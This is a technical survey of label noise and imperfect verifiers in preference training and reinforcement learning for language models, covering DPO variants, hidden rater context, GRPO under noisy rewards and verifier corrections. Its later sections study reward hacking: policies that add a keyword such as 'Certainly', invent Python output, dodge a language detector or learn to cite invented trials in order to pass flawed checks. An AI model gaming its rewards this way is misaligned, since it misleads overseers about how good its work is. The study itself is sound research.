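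Developers can also pay for *repeated labels*. If three raters have the same firm view of a pair and each slips independently 10 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But by the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 300 labels on 300 different pairs are worth about 192 clean labels, while three labels on each of 100 pairs are worth about 89. New pairs are therefore the better purchase if they are cheap to produce and ε is known. Repeats are mainly useful for estimating ε. A rater with firm views who slips 10 per cent of the time will contradict their own earlier choice on 18 per cent of pairs, provided they do not remember it.

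### How far flips lower performance

Wang and colleagues reversed 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in two public data sets, one of dialogues and one of summaries, and trained Llama-3.2-3B on each. GPT-5 then compared the results with responses from the same model before preference training. For the reward models, the comparison used the highest-scoring of 20 responses. These are the win rates in per cent:

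| Method | Dialogue, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Summaries, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, plain loss | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Reward model, Wang and colleagues' loss | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
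| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

When a further 40 per cent of labels were flipped, plain DPO lost about 16 points on both tasks, and label smoothing hardly helped. Robust DPO and UDPO lost between 4 and 9 points, and Dr. DPO did best on the noisiest summaries. The data already contained wrong labels before these flips were added. Wang and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of labels in real preference data are wrong. If 20 per cent of the original labels were wrong, adding 40 per cent flips would bring the total flip rate to 44 per cent, because the factors 1 − 2ε multiply (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 = 1 − 2 × 0.44).

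Better handling of noise probably does not explain the whole advantage of the robust methods. On the summaries, they beat plain DPO by about 14 points even with no added flips. So did IPO, with a win rate of 86.5 per cent, although it uses a squared loss and does not correct for flips. Results also vary between models. On a broader data set with no added flips, training the reward model with Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' unbiased loss raised the win rate of Qwen-3-8B from 54.3 to 63.9 per cent but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 68.9 to 63.6 per cent.

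To have a known reward to compare against, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used an existing sentiment classifier as the true objective and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from data with 40 per cent of the preferences flipped. DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean data. Label smoothing lowered it to 0.83, while the unbiased loss restored it to 0.99. Smoothing did help with a separate reward model and PPO, where the reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports a less favourable result on safety preferences with up to 30 per cent flips. Label smoothing and robust DPO slowed the decline, but their performance still dropped noticeably at the higher rates.

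Most of these tests flip labels at random. Corrections that assume a single flip rate do much worse when the flips follow a pattern. Xu and colleagues reversed labels according to features of the pair, then measured accuracy as how often a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the preferred response the higher implicit reward on clean test data. With 40 per cent of the training labels reversed, accuracy was 51.9 per cent for DPO, 53.9 per cent with label smoothing and 47.7 per cent for robust DPO, which is worse than guessing. Their own method reached 70.8 per cent, but the test favoured it because it estimated flips from response length, one of the features that determined them. Accuracy was also a poor guide to text quality. When the share of reversed labels rose from 20 to 40 per cent, DPO's accuracy fell by 7 points while its win rate rose by 8.

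*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels so that shorter responses appeared better. Once such flips reached 20 per cent, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. A likely reason is that a preference for short responses is easy to learn, so the policy learns it early, and Dr. DPO then gives less weight to the correct labels that contradict it.

### When raters disagree

Raters often want different things, but the flip model assumes that they share one view and sometimes record it wrongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

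Their example is a chatbot that helps American school pupils apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers the response's value by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 per cent. Mentioning them then adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But the reward model is trained on which response each person preferred, not on how much it mattered to them. Because 80 per cent of the choices favour the response without the grants, the model scores that response 1.39 higher.

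Correcting for flips makes this worse. A developer who assumes that the 20 per cent are mistakes and sets ε to 0.2 gets a corrected preference of (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 100 per cent, which removes the low-income students' preference from the reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare all pairs of responses equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a score used in voting that here equals a response's average chance of being preferred to the others. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are compared. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its average is 0.6. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. The reward model ranks B first, although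 most raters prefer A to B. If C were left out of the comparisons, A would rank first.

Pooling does not harm the ranking if the differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The reward model then ranks responses by their average value. Outside such cases, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Average value is not obviously the better target, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a rule that gives extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous if it caters to a small group that holds them.

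"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes that the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. The paper tests this on a data set in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that something hidden affects the choices. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response on 25.1 per cent of prompts written to trick a chatbot. Scoring each response by the low end of its predicted range cut this to 13.4 per cent with one version of the method and 20.3 per cent with the other. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about 2 points.

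Scores can vary widely because raters are careless or because they disagree. Asking the same people twice helps distinguish the two. If 80 per cent of raters firmly prefer one response and 20 per cent firmly prefer the other, two randomly chosen raters disagree 32 per cent of the time, but each rater makes the same choice when asked again, whereas careless raters sometimes contradict themselves. Developers need to record who gave each label to make this comparison.

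With such records, a reward model can also allow for differences between raters. The survey describes models that give each rater a reliability β, so that the chance of the rater choosing A over B is σ(β(r_A − r_B)). Someone may judge recipes well and computer code badly, so newer models let β vary with the topic. These models still assume that all raters agree about what is good. Models with a separate reward for each person or group drop that assumption, but the developer then has to decide whose reward to train on.

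### Raters who cannot see the relevant facts

Raters can also agree with one another, make no slips and still be wrong. Suppose one of two answers to a medical question cites a clinical trial that never took place. With no time to look it up, 80 per cent of raters choose that answer because it seems better supported. If they could check, only 20 per cent would. The flip rate on such pairs would have to be 100 per cent to explain this difference, but corrections that use a single flip rate assume it is below 50 per cent.

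Because every rater lacks the same fact, the error is systematic and persists however many labels are collected. A policy trained on this reward can learn to invent trials. To find the error, developers have to check the sources for a sample of answers. They can then give raters the means to check sources themselves, or correct the reward on answers of this kind.

### Separating values from irrationality

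All of this assumes that people tend to choose what they value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether behaviour alone could support that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what the person values, and a planner, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer must infer both from behaviour alone.

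Without further assumptions this is impossible, because some planner connects any reward function to any behaviour. A man who eats cake every day may love cake and pursue it sensibly, or hate cake and be consistently bad at avoiding it. Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help here, and measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any that fit:

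- The person values nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The person values exactly the actions they take and is perfectly rational.
- The person values the opposite of every action they take and is perfectly anti-rational.

Also, reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour produces another explanation that fits equally well and is about as short. An AI that picked the wrong one could do nearly as much harm as possible by the person's real standards.

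The flip model has the same ambiguity. The observed share (1 − 2ε)p + ε stays the same if p is replaced by 1 − p and ε by 1 − ε. If 70 per cent of labels favour A, then 75 per cent of people may prefer A with 10 per cent of labels wrong, or 25 per cent may prefer it with 90 per cent of labels wrong. Developers rule out the second possibility by assuming that ε is below one half. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, but no amount of preference data can confirm it.

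Armstrong and Mindermann propose making such assumptions openly. They call them *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so they must already share many of these assumptions, and a small set might be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations are short, given a reasonable choice of programming language, but they only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, citing evidence about how complicated human biases are.

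Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan gave a more optimistic reply in *Human irrationality* (2021). Using simulated people with known biases, they showed that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's values than rational behaviour does, if the observer has the right model of the bias. For example, someone who always chose the better of two responses would reveal only their order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people err more often when the responses are closer in value, so their error rate also reveals the size of the gap.

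Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could lead to worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour and relying on prior beliefs. Suppose raters choose as if every long answer were worth 1 more than it is, and 75 per cent of them choose a long answer over a short one. A model that allows for the bias gives an estimate of 1.10 − 1 = 0.10 for how much better the long answer is, while one that treats the raters as merely noisy gives 1.10. The developer can estimate the bias by showing raters the same content at two lengths, but calling the result a bias requires the normative assumption that extra length has no value of its own.

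## Training against a verifier that errs at random

A verifier's mistakes resemble flipped preference labels, but right and wrong responses usually have different flip rates. Let V be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let the measured reward U be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Write f for the false positive rate and m for the false negative rate. A right response passes with probability 1 − m and a wrong one with probability f, so

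$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid V]=f+(1-f-m)V=f+JV.$$

The verifier in the audit example had f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, so a right response earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The gap is J = 0.6.

The equation assumes that the verifier errs at random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right. Real verifiers break this assumption to varying degrees, and the corrections below can fail when the chance of an error also depends on the question.

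### How J sets the direction of learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how GRPO trains a policy with such a verifier. In its simplest model, the policy answers a single prompt and is wrong with probability p. Training adjusts the log-odds of a wrong response, log(p/(1 − p)). We can derive the change in p in three steps.

1. The verifier passes a share q = f + J(1 − p) of responses, so the rewards have a standard deviation of s = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO divides by s, which makes the average advantage of a right response J/s higher than that of a wrong one.
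2. Raising the log-odds slightly raises the log-probability of a wrong response by 1 − p times as much, and lowers that of a right response by p times as much. Weighting both effects by how often each response occurs and by its advantage gives an average change in the log-odds of −ηp(1 − p)J/s, where η is the learning rate.
3. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Together these give

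$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the probability of a wrong response shrinks if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and grows if J is negative. In practice, groups are finite, so chance still moves the policy when J = 0, though less in larger groups. If p is exactly 1, nothing changes whatever the verifier does, because there is never a right response to reinforce.

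Most prompts have several right solutions. In the full model, the right solution that the policy uses most often at the start gradually replaces the others, while the wrong solutions become equally likely. This happens with a perfect verifier too, so a drop in the variety of solutions does not show that the rewards are noisy.

### Whether noise changes only the speed

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its end point. As long as J is positive, p falls towards zero, just as it does without noise. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

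In the paper's own equation, noise also changes s, so the delay is not a constant factor. With the example verifier, going from 50 per cent wrong responses to 5 per cent takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect one, and going from 50 to 0.5 per cent takes about 5.8 times as long. When a perfect verifier passes nearly every response, the rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the rare failure. A verifier that rejects 30 per cent of right responses keeps the standard deviation near 0.46, so this amplification is lost. The share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, compared with 1/t² for a perfect verifier or one that makes only false positives. Cutting that share to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps, rather than about three times as many. A training run with a fixed budget may therefore stop well short of the common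 end point.

The result also depends on training without a KL penalty. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, a perfect verifier multiplies the odds of a right response by exp(1/β). If errors are resampled and the rewards are not normalised, a noisy verifier multiplies them by only exp(J/β). Starting from even odds with β = 0.5, a perfect verifier leads to 88 per cent right responses and the example verifier to 77 per cent, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues similarly find that under GRPO with a penalty, p settles between zero and its value under the reference policy, and stays close to the reference value when J is small.

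The model also assumes very large groups, small updates and a separate log-odds for each prompt, whereas a real network shares its parameters across prompts. The error rates may change during training, but p keeps falling only while J stays positive.

### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. They treated each problem's test suite as the truth and flipped its verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of 594 validation problems at the first attempt. These are the results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs:

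| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the equation predicts, although only one setting had a negative J. The experiment cannot confirm the claim about the end point, because the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would have done.

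The two settings with J = 0.3 show that J alone does not determine the speed of learning, because false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their 1/t and 1/t² results, but those results predict the opposite, since false negatives slow the last stage of learning. The runs were far from that stage. For a prompt that the policy gets right 12.8 per cent of the time, the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. Few responses are right at that point, so rejecting most of the right ones still leaves a small number of reliable passes, whereas accepting 70 per cent of the wrong ones makes most of the passes wrong. In groups of eight the factor is only about 1.25, because with false negatives most groups contain no pass and give no signal.

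The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the model predicts. If we treat the validation average as a single prompt, the equation predicts that a fall from 12.8 to 0.16 per cent would take more than a thousand times as long as the clean run's rise to 20.8 per cent, but both happened within the same 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which the software cut off and scored as zero, so that the true J was below −0.1. Bad behaviour learned on one prompt may also have spread to others through shared parameters.

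### Two corrections

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to undo the effect of the errors. The *backward correction* inverts the first equation to recover the true reward:

$$\hat V=\frac{U-f}{1-f-m}.$$

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 for a pass and (0 − 0.1)/0.6 = −0.17 for a fail. A correct response passes 70 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average. A wrong response passes 10 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 on average. These averages equal the true rewards.

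The idea comes from earlier work on Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action. In 2020, Jingkang Wang, Yang Liu and Bo Li described reward errors with a table of flip probabilities and derived a substitute reward whose average equals the true reward. The unbiased loss for flipped preference labels works the same way.

The backward correction moves the two rewards apart, whereas shrinkage moved them closer together. Shrinkage gives the best guess about one response from one verdict. The backward correction can be far off for a single response but is right on average, which suits training if the errors average out over many verdicts. In that case, dividing the reward by J has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient by J, and it restores the 88 per cent in the example above. If the same wrong response passes every time, the policy can learn to produce it, and a larger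 reward for passing strengthens that incentive.

The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate, m. It replaces the reward with a weight of m for a pass and m − 1 for a fail, here 0.3 and −0.7. The average weight of a right response is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and that of a wrong response is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, or −J. Right responses therefore contribute nothing to the update on average, while wrong responses become less likely. Since probabilities sum to one, this makes right responses more likely. The average update is J times the one that the true reward would produce.

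The two weights are also the original rewards of 1 and 0 minus 0.7. Subtracting a constant does not change the average update, so the uncorrected rewards already push the policy in the same direction on average. The backward correction subtracts a different constant and divides by J, which changes the length of the average update but not its direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the constant in the forward correction does not change the direction of the average update, but argue that it still matters in real training, where batches are finite and GRPO clips large changes.

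### The cost when J is close to zero

Suppose both error rates are 0.45, so J is 0.1. The backward correction turns a pass into 5.5 and a fail into −4.5. The corrected reward of a right response then has a variance of m(1 − m)/J² = 24.75, compared with 0.58 for the example verifier, and estimating its average to the same precision takes about 42 times as many responses. The extra responses are needed because the verdicts are weak. Without the division by J, the rewards would vary less, but the difference between right and wrong responses would shrink in proportion.

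The division does make errors in the estimated rates more serious. If J is 0.1 and the developer estimates it at 0.05, every corrected reward is twice as large as it should be relative to the KL penalty. A negative estimate of J would reverse the direction of training, so Cai and colleagues' code keeps the estimate above a small positive number.

They tested this by giving both methods wrong rates in training runs where the true rates were f = 0.1 and m = 0.2. The backward correction still did well when the assumed rates were too low, but its accuracy fell when they were too high. The forward correction gave nearly the same accuracy for every assumed false negative rate between 0.1 and 0.3. We would expect this, because a wrong rate only shifts the constant that the forward correction subtracts.

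### Why group normalisation cancels the correction

Passing corrected rewards to GRPO as usual has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which removes the correction's shift, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes its stretch. In the earlier example, where two of eight programs pass, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or the corrected 1.5 and −0.17. The forward weights of 0.3 and −0.7 also give these advantages. When only two rewards are possible, this normalisation cancels any rescaling that keeps a pass above a fail.

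Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into GRPO's loss. Their backward version subtracts the mean value of the other responses in the group and divides by a fixed or slowly changing number. The forward version subtracts nothing further by default, because subtracting the group's mean would turn the method back into ordinary training on noisy rewards.

These choices change more than the treatment of errors. If all eight responses fail, GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction gives each response a weight of −0.7 and makes all of them less likely. The constant can also be a poor baseline. On a prompt where 5 per cent of responses are right, the example verifier passes 13 per cent, and the average squared weight is nearly four times what it would be with a baseline of 0.13. To isolate the benefit of the correction, a comparison would have to include uncorrected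 rewards with the same baseline and scale. None of the five variants in the synthetic-noise comparison meets this condition.

### Estimating the false negative rate by appeals

Error rates estimated by hand-checking can go out of date during training, so Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate at every step using *appeals*. A rule-based verifier grades all the responses, and a small language model, TinyV, regrades a random 10 per cent of the rejected ones.

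Suppose the rule-based verifier accepts 300 of 1,000 responses and rejects 700. TinyV rechecks 70 of the rejected ones and overturns 9. Since it saw a tenth of them, the estimated number of false negatives is 90. If all 300 accepted responses are right, there are 390 right responses in total and the false negative rate is 90/390 = 23 per cent. In general, with k overturned verdicts, an appeal probability a and n accepted responses,

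$$\hat m=\frac{k/a}{k/a+n}.$$

This is the version in the appendix, apart from two tiny constants that prevent division by zero. The formula in the main text has only k in the denominator, so it gives roughly 1/a. With these settings that is 10, which cannot be a rate. Anyone implementing the method should use the appendix version.

A single estimate in this example has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues therefore smooth the estimates with a gain of 0.1, which reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points if the rate is steady. Smoothing cannot remove TinyV's own bias. If TinyV also accepted 10 per cent of the 610 responses that really are wrong, the average estimate would rise from 23 to 33 per cent. The problem is worst on hard prompts, where most rejected responses are wrong.

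### What the corrections achieved

Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems and measured accuracy on six test sets, with 16 samples per problem and five random seeds. These are the average scores for a single attempt, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based verifier | Language-model judge | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
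| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

"Appeals only" rewards the responses that TinyV accepts on appeal but does not change the update. It did worse than the plain rule-based verifier on three of the four models. Adding the forward correction gave the best average on all four, between 1.4 and 2.4 points above the rule-based verifier. When models had eight attempts at each problem, adding the correction scored 2.9 and 1.3 points above the rule-based verifier on two models and 0.2 and 0.9 points below it on the other two.

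The judge's poor results fit its error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500 problems a language-model verifier had a false positive rate of 33.6 per cent and a false negative rate of 16.2 per cent, which gives a J of 0.50. A rule-based verifier had a false negative rate of 10.4 per cent and no false positives, which gives a J of 0.90.

In a harder test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cai and colleagues set the false positive rate to 20 per cent and the false negative rate to 5 or 45 per cent, depending on the format of the question and the answer. The verifier always gave the same verdict on a given answer. Training with uncorrected rewards lowered average accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2 per cent and with the forward correction to 31.9 per cent.

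J was at least 0.35 for every format in this test, so Rad and colleagues' equation would predict slower learning, not a decline. The size of the recovery is also hard to attribute to the corrections. Both corrections are straight-line functions of the verdict, so without group normalisation they don't change the average direction of the update, whatever the errors depend on. Much of the gain probably came from replacing the normalisation.

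Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities unrelated to mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 73.9 per cent both before training and after training on clean rewards. Training on noisy rewards lowered this to 43.9 per cent, while the two corrected versions scored 73.8 and 74.2 per cent.

### When a whole group shares the error

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses without any correction. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, and the reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, each time a prompt came up, they chose at random whether to flip every test result for its group of 16 responses. A flip rate of 20 per cent makes both error rates 20 per cent, so J is 0.6.

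Plesner and colleagues averaged two evaluations late in training and compared them with a clean baseline of 0.890. The loss was less than 1 percentage point at each tested flip rate up to 20 per cent, 1.4 points at 25 per cent and 2.0 points at 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They state that their results do not establish a general threshold for tolerable noise. All the evaluations used the same 90 problems, and the intervals do not include the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The often-cited limit of 15 per cent, which Gupta and Joshi also give, comes from an earlier version of the paper.

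Higher error rates greatly reduced performance. The best score in each run was 8.3 points below the clean baseline at 40 per cent and 30.1 points below at 50 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, where J is zero, the best score averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Plesner and colleagues had left the reward's penalty for responses without a code block intact, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

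Flipping the rewards of a whole group is mild noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage but doesn't change their sizes, so with a flip rate of 10 per cent the average advantage is 0.8 times the clean one. Flipping the rewards of individual responses can also rank a wrong response above a right one, and it increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. If rewards are pass-or-fail and the policy gets a prompt right 94 per cent of the time, individual flips at the same rate leave only about 54 per cent of the clean difference in average advantage between right and wrong responses.

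Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of noise at a flip rate of 10 per cent. These are the best validation rewards:

| What each flip changes | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean baseline) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

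J was 0.8 in all four noisy settings, but noise that affected responses separately reduced performance by 3 to 5 points, while noise shared by the group reduced it by at most 1.4. Most of these settings had only one or two seeds. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their method of generating errors gives the same distribution of advantages when the two rates are swapped, so the experiment cannot show which kind of error does more harm.

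On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, flipping the rewards of whole groups made almost no difference. The best score was 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 at a flip rate of 5 per cent and 0.603 at 30 per cent, each from a single run. Scores varied much more with real judges. When a language model predicted the MBPP test results instead of running the tests, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

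Tolerance to random errors also depends on the model and the training method. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards of whole questions. With 40 per cent of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30 per cent flipped, although J was still 0.4, a value at which the equation predicts only slower learning. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, but the training did not clip the importance ratio. Clipping it raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points in a short test.

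## Errors that follow the response, and what they do to training

Real verifiers often make mistakes on some kinds of response and not on others. The equation for a verifier that errs at random gave every wrong response the same chance of passing, f, and every right one the same chance, 1 − m. Let a(y) be the amount by which the average reward of a particular response y differs from that:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid y]=f+J\,V(y)+a(y).$$

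The constant f drops out of the average update, as any constant baseline does, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=J\,\mathbb{E}\big[V\,\nabla\log\pi\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[a\,\nabla\log\pi\big].$$

The first term is J times the update that the true reward would give. The second term makes responses more likely if the verifier scores them higher for some reason other than being right. With random error, a(y) is zero for every response, so the second term is zero. If the verifier scores responses higher for containing a stock phrase, a(y) is positive for those responses, and training makes the phrase more common.

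J does not measure this second term. Whatever its pattern, a(y) averages zero within each of the two groups, because f is the average acceptance rate among wrong responses and 1 − m is the average among right ones.

### Two verifiers with the same J

Suppose a policy gives right answers 50 per cent of the time, wrong answers with a stock phrase 5 per cent of the time and other wrong answers 45 per cent of the time. Two verifiers each reject 30 per cent of right answers at random and accept 10 per cent of wrong ones. The first accepts wrong answers at random, while the second accepts all the wrong answers with the stock phrase and no other wrong answers. Both would have a J of 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 in an audit.

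From the second verifier, a wrong answer with the phrase earns 1, while a right answer earns only 0.7 on average. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results as the penalty gets weaker:

| KL coefficient β | Right answers, first verifier | Right answers, second verifier | Pass rate, second verifier | J, second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.60 |
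| 0.5 | 77% | 71% | 63% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 68% | 78% | −0.24 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 33% | 90% | −0.30 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 2% | 99% | −0.30 |

With the second verifier, the share of right answers rises at first and then falls almost to zero, while the pass rate keeps rising. J falls below zero because the policy mostly gives the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

A third verifier with the same J leads to a different outcome. It never rejects a right answer, but it always accepts one class of wrong answers, which makes up 40 per cent of all wrong answers, so J is again 1 − 0.4 − 0 = 0.6. Right answers and accepted wrong answers now earn the same reward, so training removes only the other wrong answers. The policy started with 50 per cent right answers and 20 per cent in the accepted class, so the share of right answers cannot rise above 50/70, or 71 per cent.

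### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced all three outcomes in real training runs. Their task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They added one kind of error at a time to this checker and trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These are the shares of 500 new problems that each model solved at a single attempt, in per cent:

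| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
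| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues classify the random errors as delaying training, because the models learned more slowly but ended near the clean result. But when the checker rejected half of the right answers at random, OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points below the clean run, and the experiment does not show whether longer training would have closed the gap.

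Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed learning, because the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected answers with the formula marker, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Its false negative rate started close to 1, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo3-7B got round the rule by repeating English words in a pattern that the language detector did not recognise as English, so false negatives can teach strange habits. If a verifier rejected every answer on some topic, the policy could not avoid the error and would learn nothing there.

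Systematic false positives did much more harm. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response in a group then passed, so group normalisation left no training signal. The policy had learned to get close to the right answer, and the reward did not favour exact answers over close ones.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by having the checker accept approximate answers only above the true value, or only below it. This checker makes fewer errors on any given set of responses, yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that one-sided errors push the policy towards over- or underestimating. For example, suppose the true value is 100, the checker accepts anything from 100 to 110, and the model's arithmetic is off by up to 5 in either direction. About half of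 the answers centred on 100 would fail, but all of those centred on 105 would pass. If the checker accepted anything from 90 to 110, all the answers centred on 100 would pass too.

### Why one word capped learning and another destroyed it

Both keyword checkers accepted any answer that was correct or contained the keyword, so the difference came from how the models used the two words. With "Certainly", they put the word at the start and then did the sum much as before. With "python", they wrote Python code, which was never run, and made up its output.

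A policy can learn to use a word more easily than it can learn to give right answers. At the start, an answer without the keyword passes only about 20 per cent of the time, whereas an answer with it always passes, so both keywords become more common. Once nearly every answer contains the keyword, the reward no longer depends on the arithmetic, and accuracy stays roughly at the level the new habit produces. Writing "Certainly" hardly affects the arithmetic, but inventing program output ruins it.

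Egashira and colleagues measure this effect with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern t. They compute each response's advantage from the exact checker, A*, and average it over S_t, the set of responses that contain the pattern:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i).$$

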